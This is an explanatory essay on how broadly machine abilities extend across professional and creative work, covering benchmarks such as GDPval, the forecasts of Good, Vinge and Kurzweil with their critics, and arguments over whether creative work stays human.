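# How broadly machine abilities extend across professional and creative work

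## What does it mean for a machine's abilities to be broad?

The breadth of a machine's abilities is the range of fields in which it reaches a stated standard. A chess program that beats every human player but does nothing else has almost no breadth. Generative models, which train on existing text, images, sound or video and then produce new examples, do at least some work in law, programming, illustration and fiction. How far that range extends is disputed. The mathematician I. J. Good, the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected machines to match people at every intellectual task and then to improve themselves. Other writers expected creative work to stay a human advantage. Testing either claim requires first setting a standard and deciding what to count.

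### Level and breadth

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes a grid for classifying systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The grid rates a system's performance, meaning how well it does a given task compared with people, and its generality, or breadth, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches a target performance. The performance levels run from "emerging" (equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better) through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults to "superhuman" (better than everyone). Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, is near the top for performance but is classed as narrow.

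A system's abilities can be broad at one level of performance and narrow at a higher one. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as general systems at the "emerging" level, but as "competent" only on some tasks, such as short essays and simple programs. Their grid has only two categories of breadth, narrow and general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) replaces these with five grades of generality, based on how many task domains a system masters.

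The choice of people to compare a system with matters as much. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose comparing it with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use a well-educated adult as the standard. Neither comparison shows how well a system does professional work, since it could draft contracts better than nine adults in ten and still be worse than any practising lawyer. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their definition covers general cognitive ability but excludes the specialised know-how people are paid for.

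Averages cause a different trouble. Suppose that two systems take tests in five fields, each with a maximum of 100.

| | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 70, 70, 70, 70, 70 | 95, 95, 95, 60, 5 |
| Ordinary average | 70 | 70 |
| Fields at 50 or above | 5 | 4 |
| Fields at 70 or above | 5 | 3 |
| Fields at 90 or above | 0 | 3 |
| Geometric mean | 70 | 48 |
| Harmonic mean | 70 | 20 |
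| Lowest score | 70 | 5 |

The two systems have the same average score, but which one is broader depends on the threshold. If a score of 70 is good enough, the even system is broader. If a client will pay only for work that scores at least 90, the uneven system is broader, because it reaches 90 in three fields and the even system reaches it in none.

The lower rows follow a proposal by Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. For scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ he uses the generalised mean

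$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

in which the exponent $p$ controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. At $p = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary average, as $p$ approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, at $p = -1$ the harmonic mean, and as $p$ falls without limit it gives the lowest score. Fourati's own measure averages the results from $p = -1$ to $p = 1$. He wants the stricter means because abilities depend on one another: someone with a very poor working memory will reason poorly too. That is a good argument about faculties which a single piece of work needs all at once. It is weaker for separate fields. A person who wants a contract checked loses nothing if the same system writes bad music, and for questions of that kind a count of fields above a stated threshold is more informative than any mean. The uneven profile in the table, often called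 jaggedness, resembles what Hendrycks and colleagues found in the models of 2025.

### Tasks, projects, occupations and fields

A task is one request with one result. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations for their test, *GDPval*. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a spreadsheet, legal memo or slide deck.

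A project is a whole commission, from the client's brief to the finished files, while a task may be only one part of that work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, in areas such as architecture, game development and video production. The median project took its professional 11.5 hours. Some GDPval tasks take that long or longer, so length doesn't distinguish projects from tasks.

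An occupation consists of the tasks one person is employed to do and the surrounding work that produces no deliverable. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 227 financial analysts, management consultants and lawyers for *APEX-Agents* and found that core activities took up only 47% of their time. Meetings, messages, administration and learning filled most of the rest. Tests of professional work mostly leave that part out: GDPval has no tasks that depend on communication between people, and the Remote Labor Index excludes work such as tutoring and managing a team. A system could therefore pass every item in both and still be unable to hold down a job. Tests also sample only a small part of the work that does produce a deliverable. The 220 GDPval tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues published involve 208 of the 1,470 occupational tasks they counted in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's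 database of occupations.

A field, such as law, mathematics or fiction, is wider still, and has its own body of knowledge and its own standards for good work. The number of occupations in a field varies, from many in law to barely one in poetry. The borders between fields are a matter of convention, so someone who counts law as one field will measure the same system's breadth differently from someone who counts tax law and criminal law separately. A claim that a machine can work "in most fields" therefore needs to come with a list of the fields counted.

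### How a generative model is made

A language model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it on text from books, websites and computer programs. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the one that actually follows more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, which requires grammar, a great many facts and some of the reasoning that people have written down. Developers train many image models in a related way, by adding noise to captioned pictures and training the model to remove it.

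No one has to choose the fields at this stage. The model learns something about every subject people have left text or pictures about, and more about subjects with a lot of this material.

Post-training comes next and shapes how the model answers and acts. Part of it relies on human ratings. People read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the main model towards answers that the second model scores highly. This works in any field where people have preferences, including fiction, but it rewards whatever raters like in the time they have to judge.

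The other main signal is the verifiable reward, which a program can check. The model attempts a mathematical problem or a piece of software many times, a checker goes through the proof or runs the software's tests, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. A developer can repeat this millions of times without paying raters. But someone has to write the checker, and nobody knows how to write one that recognises a good short story. Developers or customers can also fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small, chosen set of material, such as the works of one novelist.

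### Agents and scaffolds

A model on its own takes an input and returns an output. To do a project, it also has to open files, run programs and read the results. For that it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and instructions. The model and its scaffold together form an agent. The AI developer Anthropic, which also calls the scaffold a "harness", describes its job as processing inputs, coordinating the model's calls to tools and returning results. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes this vocabulary as confusing to both newcomers and practitioners.

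The scaffold sends the model a task and a list of tools, and the model responds with a command, such as opening a spreadsheet. The scaffold executes the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model issues its next command. This repeats until the model submits the finished work. Vidgen and colleagues gave their agents simulated offices with nine applications and an average of 166 files. They stopped any attempt that ran past 250 steps, because by then the agent was usually stuck repeating itself.

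A test score measures a model in a particular scaffold, working under particular instructions. Patwardhan and colleagues showed the effect of instructions with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. Without retraining the model, they told it to convert its documents into images and inspect them before handing them in. The share of runs in which it inspected its own work rose from 15% to 97%, and its win rate against professionals rose by 5 percentage points. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, while granting that this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. They are surely right when the question is what work a machine can deliver, but the scaffold makes it harder to tell what the model itself has learned.

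### Blind comparisons and rubrics

In a blind comparison, an expert in the occupation reads the request and ranks the machine's work against a professional's without being told which is which. The win-or-tie rate is the share of these comparisons in which the expert ranks the machine's work at least as high as the professional's. For GDPval, each comparison took the expert more than an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the blinding was imperfect, because some models had recognisable styles and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

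A machine can have a win-or-tie rate of 50% and still lose more often than it wins. If it wins 30 of 100 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 50, its win-or-tie rate is 50%, but the professionals' rate is 70%. The rate also doesn't measure how badly the machine lost. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, the most common verdict was that its work was usable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the verdicts were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. In another 23%, the new expert preferred the machine's work. Experts differ a good deal over quality. On GDPval, pairs of graders agreed 71% of the time, while two people choosing a winner by coin toss would agree half the time. Some later studies replace the expert with a model to save money, and *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports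 that its AI judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons.

The Remote Labor Index uses a measure similar to the win-or-tie rate. Mazeika and colleagues call it the automation rate, and it is the share of whole projects in which judges find the machine's work at least as good as the paid professional's. The judges use the professional's version as a reference and ask whether a reasonable client would accept the machine's version as the commissioned work. A machine therefore gets no credit for matching work that no client would accept.

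A rubric is a list of requirements that experts write in advance. A judge marks each one as met or not met, without comparing the work with anyone else's. The rubrics of Vidgen and colleagues have one to ten criteria per task. In their tests at the start of 2026, the best agent met every criterion on 24.0% of its attempts, while the average share of criteria it met was 39.5%. A client may well prefer the stricter measure, which gives zero to an analyst's report with four figures right and the fifth wrong, where the share of criteria met would be 80%.

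Narrow criteria are much easier to judge than overall quality. An AI judge matched human experts on 98.5% of 747 individual criteria in APEX-Agents, far above the agreement between experts on GDPval. But a rubric misses whatever its writers left out. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics and gave them up because a design could satisfy every criterion and still fall short of professional standards. This problem is worse for fiction, images and music, where comparing works is usually better, even though it brings in the judges' taste.

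### Coverage and transfer

A system can achieve the same high scores in forty occupations through either coverage or transfer. In coverage, its developers train it on each kind of work separately, with examples, raters and checkers for every one. In transfer, training in some fields improves its work in others that it was not trained on.

Coverage and transfer lead to different forecasts. Suppose developers train a model intensively in ten of thirty fields. With coverage alone, the model does not improve in the other twenty until someone pays for the data and raters, so the forecast depends on where training material is cheap and which work is valuable enough to justify the cost. With strong transfer, the model also improves in some of those twenty, including fields no developer had in mind and jobs that do not exist yet. Coverage alone could still extend machines' abilities to every field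 eventually, but developers would have to pay to train them for each one.

Mazeika and colleagues compare AI with the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did sums for a living but could not do the new jobs those people retrained for. They argue that AI is different because it already has general cognitive skills, and that a system able to do all current remote work could probably learn new jobs as they arose. They add the condition that the system must not have achieved this by overfitting, that is, by fitting the test's own tasks too closely. Most of the disagreement is over whether that condition holds.

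Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, illustrate the danger with a story about engineers who build robots to play ball games. One engineer prepares a robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. Another prepares a robot for all three games, and it plays all three. The story shows the limits of coverage well, but it does not show transfer, because the successful robot was trained for polo.

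To show transfer, an experimenter has to train a model in one field, keep another field out of that training, and measure the model's performance in the second field before and after. This is hard with generative models because their initial training already includes something about nearly every subject. "Not trained on" can therefore usually mean only that post-training left the field out, and outsiders seldom know what a company's post-training contained. A related problem is that a model's score is weak evidence of general ability if the model has already seen the answers, so Burnell and colleagues ask for private test questions.

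## Why did Good, Vinge and Kurzweil expect machines to match people at everything?

Good, Vinge and Kurzweil made their first forecasts long before any system attempted work in dozens of professions, so they had no test results to rely on. Good made broad ability part of a definition, Vinge expected it to follow from faster hardware, and Kurzweil expected engineers to copy it from the human brain. They also gave dates, some of which have now passed.

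### Good's definition

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument from there is short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
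3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need to make.

Good doesn't explain why the machine could improve on itself. Presumably, since people designed it, a better designer than those people should be able to improve on their work. Step 4 also requires each generation to gain enough design skill to produce the next, and critics have disputed the mathematics of that ever since. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes the passage along with Good's condition on step 5, that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

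Good's argument assumes the machine's breadth in step 1, through its definition. "All the intellectual activities" includes composing, diagnosing and arguing a case in court, and Good infers that the machine would be skilled at design because design is also an intellectual activity. The later steps don't show that people could build a machine that fits the definition, or that a machine that overtook people in one activity would overtake them in the rest.

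The argument also uses only one item on the list, designing machines. Steps 2 to 4 would work equally well with a machine that far surpassed every engineer at this but couldn't write a poem. Breadth matters for the conclusion, since people would still have inventing to do in any field where the machine was poor. A superb designer might soon design a broad machine, but that assumes the only thing missing is skill at design, and not, for instance, examples of good work to learn from.

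Good had separate reasons for thinking that people could build such a machine. He thought its designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both, and he offered a theory of how groups of neurons store memories and meanings. In quotations collected by Organism.earth, he estimates that computers might become about a million times as fast as the brain, says the machine would need to do a very large number of things in parallel, and remarks that machines are better at routine calculation while people are better at imagination. None of this explains how a machine would come to write good fiction. Good still thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

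### Vinge's hardware trend

Vinge adopted Good's feedback loop and forecast how it would start. He thought greater-than-human intelligence might come from computers, from large networks of computers and their users, from interfaces that closely link a person to a machine, or from biological improvements to the brain. He called its arrival the Singularity, a point past which people's existing models of the future stop working.

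Vinge argued that "intelligence amplification", which gives people better interfaces to computers, was the easier of these routes, because a person already has a human range of abilities and evolution had solved the hardest problems. He thought that even in 1993 someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. A computer on its own starts without those abilities, so anyone predicting that route has to explain how it would gain them. Vinge relied largely on the steady improvement of hardware, and he wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

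Vinge's window depended on how much computing a brain does, and he reported that experts disagreed about this. At a workshop in August 1992, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power. Most participants accepted an estimate that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people usually assume. If so, the hardware might be short by a factor of ten billion. The two minorities' estimates differed by a factor of ten million, or about 23 doublings. Even if computers doubled in power every year, that difference would move the date by about 23 years, nearly the width of Vinge's window.

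Vinge did not think hardware would be enough. He expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought intelligent machines would arrive only once computers were substantially more powerful than brains. He gave no estimate of how long this would take. He also distinguished a mind that is merely fast from one that is better in kind, and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever have a human insight. This question is a problem for his own forecast, because faster hardware speeds up what a program can already do, but the trend in hardware gives no reason to expect the program to gain abilities it lacks.

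Vinge also described the signs people would see as machines approached human ability. He expected automation to replace people in increasingly high-level jobs. Software for algebra and computer-aided design already spared professionals most of the drudgery, he wrote, and truly productive work was passing to a smaller and more elite fraction of humanity. He expected the old predictions of technological unemployment to finally come true. He thought creative workers would notice the change too, and he had heard comic-book writers worry about how to create spectacular effects once commonplace technology could produce anything visible.

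Vinge pictured machines moving up from simple jobs to elite ones. Recent models fit this only in part because their abilities are uneven. A model may draft a respectable legal memo yet fail to finish an office task that a trainee would complete, so machines need not take over tasks in the order that employers rank jobs.

### Kurzweil's calculation

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that technology, like biological evolution, uses the products of one stage to make the next, so its rate of progress rises exponentially. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and a new method takes over. He counted five such methods in computing, from the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census to integrated circuits, and expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth.

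The two main quantities in his model are $V$, the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and $W$, the world's knowledge of how to build computers.

$$V = c_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 V$$

The first equation makes computing power proportional to knowledge. The second makes knowledge grow in proportion to computing power, because better computers help people design the next ones. Together they give $dW/dt = c_1 c_2 W$, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then lets the money spent on computing, $N$, grow exponentially too, so that $dW/dt = c_2 N V$. The rate of growth now rises exponentially as well, and he calls the result double exponential growth. (The general solution he prints has only the square of time in its exponent, which is slower than his equations imply. The curve he fits to the data has the right form.)

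That curve gives $C$, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year $y$:

$$C(y) = 10^{\,6 \times 3.4^{(y-1900)/100} \,-\, 11}$$

For 1900 this comes to one calculation every 100,000 seconds, or a little over a day. For 2000 it comes to about 2.5 billion calculations a second. Kurzweil estimates the brain's capacity by multiplying its neurons, the connections of each neuron and the calculations that each connection makes in a second:

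$$10^{11} \times 10^{3} \times 200 = 2 \times 10^{16}$$

The curve reaches this number late in 2023, which matches his statement that $1,000 would buy the capacity of one human brain "around the year 2023". He assumes the human race has ten billion brains, which together perform $2 \times 10^{26}$ calculations a second. The curve reaches that total in 2049.

Kurzweil points out that if the brain's capacity is ten times higher than he thought, the date moves by only three years. The growth rate matters much more, and his later figures disagree with the curve. He reports in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as it had when his 2005 book came out. The curve rises about 220,000-fold over the same period, some twenty times more. Computing per dollar doubled about every sixteen months, rather than about every twelve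 as on the curve.

If the curve was right about 2005, $1,000 bought roughly one thirty-seventh of a brain's computing power in 2023. If that amount doubles every sixteen months, $1,000 will buy the computing power of a whole brain around 2030. Growth of 11,200-fold is enormous, but it is close to simple exponential growth, without the extra acceleration that the 2001 model predicts. Kurzweil writes in the 2024 book that "we have kept on schedule", but the hardware is about seven years behind the 2001 curve.

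### From cheap computing to human ability

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil calls hardware with the brain's capacity "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for a machine to think like a person, and in Edge's *The Singularity* he concedes that the software is the more controversial part. His standard for "human levels" of intelligence was very broad and included musical and artistic aptitude, creativity, moving physically through the world and responding properly to emotion.

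Kurzweil found copying the brain the most compelling route to that software. Engineers would slice and scan a frozen brain, or send robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries of a living one, and then reproduce its design in a computer. He expected such robots to be viable by 2030. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) keeps the same order, with a chapter on matching the brain's computing capacity and then one on reverse engineering the brain to get its software.

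Kurzweil's 2001 essay also briefly describes another route. Engineers would train large neural networks, programs that learn from examples and are loosely modelled on neurons, and have them read the world's books, magazines and scientific journals. This is much closer to what happened, since the developers of today's language models did not scan a brain.

His two best-known dates, 2029 and 2045, aren't among the milestones he draws from the curve. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) gives 2029 as the year by which a machine would pass the Turing test. In this test, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. The 2005 book gives 2045 as the date of the Singularity.

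Kurzweil kept both dates in 2024, along with the law of accelerating returns. Other things shifted:

- **The meaning of the Singularity.** In The Futurist's *Reinventing humanity* (2006) he defined it as a period of technological change so fast that it irreversibly alters human life. In 2024 it is the event in which people merge with AI and expand their own intelligence. The merger was already part of the earlier account, but it has become the definition.
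- **The size of the gain.** *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as predicting that people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by 2045. The 2024 book has "many millions-fold".
- **The evidence for the software.** His examples in 2024 are language models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, although he still describes the method behind them as re-creating the powers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain.

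### Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, disputed the step from hardware to software. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves (2011) argued that Kurzweil's timetable requires a massive acceleration in the scientific understanding of the brain, and they saw no sign of one. They thought it more likely that a "complexity brake" would slow the work, because each advance reveals more that needs explaining. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their example that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons.

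*Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, outlines Allen's full argument. Human-level software could come from a detailed science of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building an equivalent from scratch. Allen thought the science would be too slow, and that duplication would fail because a scan shows where the parts are but not how they behave. Building from scratch looked unlikely to him because AI research was far from the goal and was not improving exponentially. AI Impacts objects that Allen makes only qualitative claims about speed, and that slow progress doesn't establish whether researchers will succeed by 2045 when no one knows how much work remains.

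In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and not addressed the arguments in the 2005 book. He gives his main answer to the claim that the brain is too complex in Edge's *One Half an Argument*. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, and he estimates that removing the repetition leaves 23 million, less than Microsoft Word. Yet describing every connection in an adult brain would take about a million times more information than the genome contains. The genome must therefore specify a fairly simple process that starts out partly random and then organises itself.

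This shows that the plan for a brain is short, but not that it is easy to read. A short text in an unknown language can go untranslated for centuries. Engineers may not need to read the genome, however. If a short procedure and a great deal of experience can produce a capable mind, they might look for a different short procedure and supply the experience themselves. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, made the related point that people can model systems they don't understand, though he was thinking of brain scanning.

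Kurzweil's 2024 book adds that learning avoids a problem that had limited earlier programs, because nobody writes the rules in a trained network. In the 1970s, researchers wrote a system of rules called MYCIN to diagnose infections and recommend treatments, and in 1979 evaluators judged it at least as good as any of the doctors they compared it with. But when its programmers corrected one mistake, they tended to cause others, because the rules interacted. A set of $n$ rules has $2^n - 1$ combinations that might go wrong, which is 3 for two rules and 1,023 for ten. Kurzweil thinks this kept such programs to a very narrow range of problems.

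Progress since 2011 counts against Allen on this point. Developers have built systems that do some professional work in many fields without first gaining a detailed science of the brain, and without the brain scans Kurzweil had relied on most. Allen thought this "from scratch" approach was unlikely to succeed by 2045. Whether these systems will be equivalent to a human mind by then is still open, so his conclusion may prove right for reasons other than the ones he gave.

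### Why would a machine be good in every field?

If the hardware arrives and engineers do copy a brain, the copy could learn many things but, like the person it came from, would be competent in very few of them. Hardly anyone is a lawyer, a surgeon and a composer, because each takes years to learn. Human-level intelligence in this sense is much narrower than competence in every field.

Kurzweil expected machines to match people at everything because machines can share what they learn. He and his colleagues spent years teaching one research computer to recognise continuous speech, playing it thousands of hours of recordings and correcting its errors. Any personal computer could then load the result in seconds. He expected that if one machine learned law and another learned surgery, all machines would have both skills.

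This is the best reason any of the three gives for expecting breadth, and it is an argument for coverage. Some machine still has to learn each field, which takes suitable material and someone or something to correct it. Loading the speech system onto a second computer gave that computer only speech recognition. Combining two skills in one mind is also harder than copying either, although a firm that only wants the work done could send each job to the right specialist program.

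Good's definition lists activities, but he gives no argument that ability at all of them rises together. His phrase "intelligence explosion" suggests that intelligence is a single quantity which, once raised, improves everything a machine does. If that is right, progress in machine design or mathematics should also appear in fiction and law. Vinge's hardware trend doesn't show that abilities rise together either. More computing lets developers train larger models, but it doesn't supply the written material or the easy checks that some fields lack.

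Kurzweil also argues from experience. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an MIT expert on AI and cognitive science, thought that a machine able to describe the content of an image was at least twenty years away. Google presented one the next month. Kurzweil takes this as typical, and adds that people stop regarding an ability as special once a machine has it. The story shows that a good expert can be badly wrong, but it is weak evidence about any particular ability that machines still lack. Kurzweil's list of earlier victories also mixes different kinds of success, since separate programs won at *Jeopardy!* and at Go, and neither could play the other's game.

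### The dated predictions in October 2026

| Prediction | Due | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine, more probable than not | 2000 | Wrong |
| Vinge: the technological means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Too vague to score |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence, not before 2005 or after 2030 | 2030 | Right about 2005, otherwise open |
| Vinge: automation of higher and higher-level jobs | No date | Right in direction, too vague to score |
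| Kurzweil: computers that read and understand documents | The 2010s | Depends on the meaning of "understand" |
| Kurzweil: the capacity of one brain for $1,000 | About 2023 | Late, by his own later figures |
| Kurzweil: a machine passes a valid Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil: robots that can scan the brain from inside | 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil: the Singularity | 2045 | Open, and hard to score even then |

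Good gave only a probability, so one miss doesn't discredit his reasoning, but he was wrong by at least a quarter of a century. Nobody has yet shown a machine that far surpasses the best people at every intellectual activity.

To his credit, Vinge described what would happen if the Singularity was not coming. Hardware performance, he wrote, would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips. By Kurzweil's figure, computing has become 11,200 times cheaper since 2005, which rules out that levelling off. Vinge's main forecast has about four years left. If machines in 2030 surpass people in some fields but not others, the forecast will be hard to judge, because he never said how many fields were required. His claim that the "technological means" would exist within thirty years seems to set an earlier date, but it is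 even harder to judge, because it could refer to sufficient hardware and nobody knows how much is sufficient.

Kurzweil's 2024 book ties his 2029 prediction to the Turing test. He has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules that he describes as much more difficult than other versions of the test. The bet makes this the easiest of the open predictions to settle. Kurzweil notes that Turing did not specify how to run the test, so a pass under looser rules would not decide the bet. He adds that in 2018 a survey of AI experts put human-level machine intelligence at around 2060, and his date looks far less eccentric now than it did then.

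*Machines of Loving Grace* quotes the stronger version of Kurzweil's prediction, in which an AI will by 2029 "do everything that any human being can do". A machine could pass for human in conversation and still be unable to repair a roof, play in a string quartet or deliver a finished architectural project. All of these tasks count under Kurzweil's 2001 standard, which includes physical movement and musical aptitude. Passing the Turing test in 2029 would therefore confirm the weaker prediction without settling the stronger one.

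Kurzweil offers no way to measure the result he predicts for 2045. Anyone can check whether computing per dollar has grown a millionfold, but he names no unit in which a person's intelligence could grow by the same factor. A brain connected to a million times more computing might not be a million times better at anything.

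## Why was creative work expected to stay human?

Kurzweil counted musical and artistic aptitude as part of human-level intelligence and expected machines to acquire both. Many other writers, from the 1840s onwards, expected machines to fall short in music and art. They made different claims, and evidence against one may not disprove the others.

The output claim is that machines cannot produce creative work as good as people's. Blind comparisons of stories, pictures or songs can test this. The process claim is that machines do not create, however good their work, because they lack something creating requires, such as intention or feeling. Blind comparisons can't settle this, because judges see only the finished work, not how it was made. The demand claim is that people will keep wanting work by other people even when machines can match it. The evidence on this comes from sales, fees and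 wages.

A publisher might reject the output claim but accept the demand claim, believing that a model writes as well as her novelists and that readers will still pay only for the novelists. An illustrator might still lose his clients even if he is right that no machine creates anything.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. In the same notes she suggested that it might compose elaborate music of any complexity if someone could express the relations between musical sounds in a form it could work on. Her remark was therefore about how the engine would produce music, and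 she allowed that the result might be impressive. Presumably, in her view, whoever wrote the instructions would have originated it.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace's claim that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything. He doubted that people can either, since nobody can be certain that their original work did not grow from what others taught them. To the weaker claim that a machine can never take anyone by surprise, he replied that machines often surprised him. He argued that people who think otherwise assume that a mind which knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it.

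Surprise is a low standard, because a faulty calculator can surprise its owner too. Turing gives a better answer later in the paper, where he suggests building a simple learning program and teaching it as one would teach a child. He expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what was happening inside it, as the developers of today's generative models are. They also don't know how to write instructions for a good sonnet. When a model writes one, it contradicts the second half of Lovelace's remark, that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to perform. Critics can still say that the model originates nothing, but they now have to credit the people who wrote the training text.

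### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden made "originating" more precise in *The Creative Mind* (1990) by distinguishing three ways of arriving at a new and valuable idea.

Combinational creativity means putting familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when Macbeth describes sleep as knitting up a frayed sleeve. Exploratory creativity means finding unnoticed possibilities within the rules of an existing style, as Bach did when he wrote preludes and fugues in every major and minor key. Transformational creativity means changing the rules themselves, allowing ideas that the old style ruled out. Arnold Schoenberg did this when he stopped organising his music around a home key.

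Boden did not rule out any of the three kinds of creativity for computers. Whether a computer could *really* be creative seemed to her partly a philosophical question about meaning and partly a moral decision about what standing to give machines, and no experiment would settle it. But her scheme lets someone defend a narrower claim about output, that machines combine and explore well but cannot transform. Most recent defenders of human creativity hold something like this.

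The narrower claim is hard to test. A program can easily break a rule of harmony at random, but it is difficult to break one so that the result is worth hearing, and listeners may need decades to decide whether it is. Critics can also disagree over whether a new work extends a style or replaces it, because the answer depends on how they describe the old rules.

### Intention and lived experience

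In 1949 the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that the only way to be certain that anyone else thinks is to be that person. People politely assume that others think, and he thought a machine that could defend its choice of words under questioning should get similar treatment. His reply answers the demand for proof but doesn't show that the machine feels anything, and more careful versions of Jefferson's view survive.

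The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made the best-known recent version of this argument in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024). He proposes that art results from making many choices. By his count, which he admits is simplified, a ten-thousand-word story takes about ten thousand choices and a hundred-word prompt takes about a hundred, so the model has to make the other 99%. Chiang thinks it can only average what other writers have done, which makes the prose bland, or imitate one of them, which makes it derivative.

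Chiang also makes an argument from intention. *Can AI Make Art?*, a post on the blog kottke.org, quotes him contrasting ChatGPT with a dog, which can communicate that it is happy to see someone although it has no words. ChatGPT can produce the words but feels and desires nothing, so in his view it isn't using language. In a conversation published by TU Dresden, he described art as a concentrated form of intention, which he considers incompatible with tools that turn small inputs into big outputs.

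The small number of choices in a prompt is a good reason to deny that the person who typed it wrote the story, but a much weaker reason to think the story will be bad, because that depends on how well the model fills in the rest. Chiang's point about averages fits a model that has only learned to predict text, but post-training moves the model towards what raters prefer, and a user can reject forty drafts before keeping one. The number of choices also doesn't track artistic importance very well. In 1917 Marcel Duchamp bought a porcelain urinal, signed it with a false name and submitted it to an exhibition as *Fountain*. He made only a handful of choices, but art historians treat *Fountain* as one of the century's most influential works.

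Chiang allows for an exception. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *A.I. and Art*, he imagines a program that needs a hundred thousand words of prompts to produce a novel of the same length that its user had in mind. He grants that this user might deserve to be called the author, but he doubts that companies want to build such a program, since they sell their programs by promising that users will get out far more than they put in. That obstacle is commercial, and a determined artist could work around it by prompting and revising at length with an ordinary model.

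In *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art* (The Atlantic, 2024), Matteo Wong agrees with Chiang that the programs lack thought and intention, but objects that Chiang doesn't account for the many ways an artist might use them. Chiang accepts the camera as an artist's tool but rejects the text-to-image generator. To hold both positions, he has to show that nobody can control a generator as much as a photographer controls a camera. That claim is about how people use the software, and whether it is true may change with the next version.

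Other critics disputed the argument about quality. Oliver (2024), in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, agreed that AI was writing poor poetry but denied that the technology itself made good art impossible. He was puzzled that systems so capable elsewhere were progressing so slowly at this, and thought Chiang had shown little interest in why. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Sorry Ted Chiang, humans aren't very original either* points out that Chiang's essay itself resembled things people had already written online, and credits humans with only slightly more originality than AI. This repeats Turing's first reply, and it works only against an argument that requires complete originality, because it still allows humans a small advantage.

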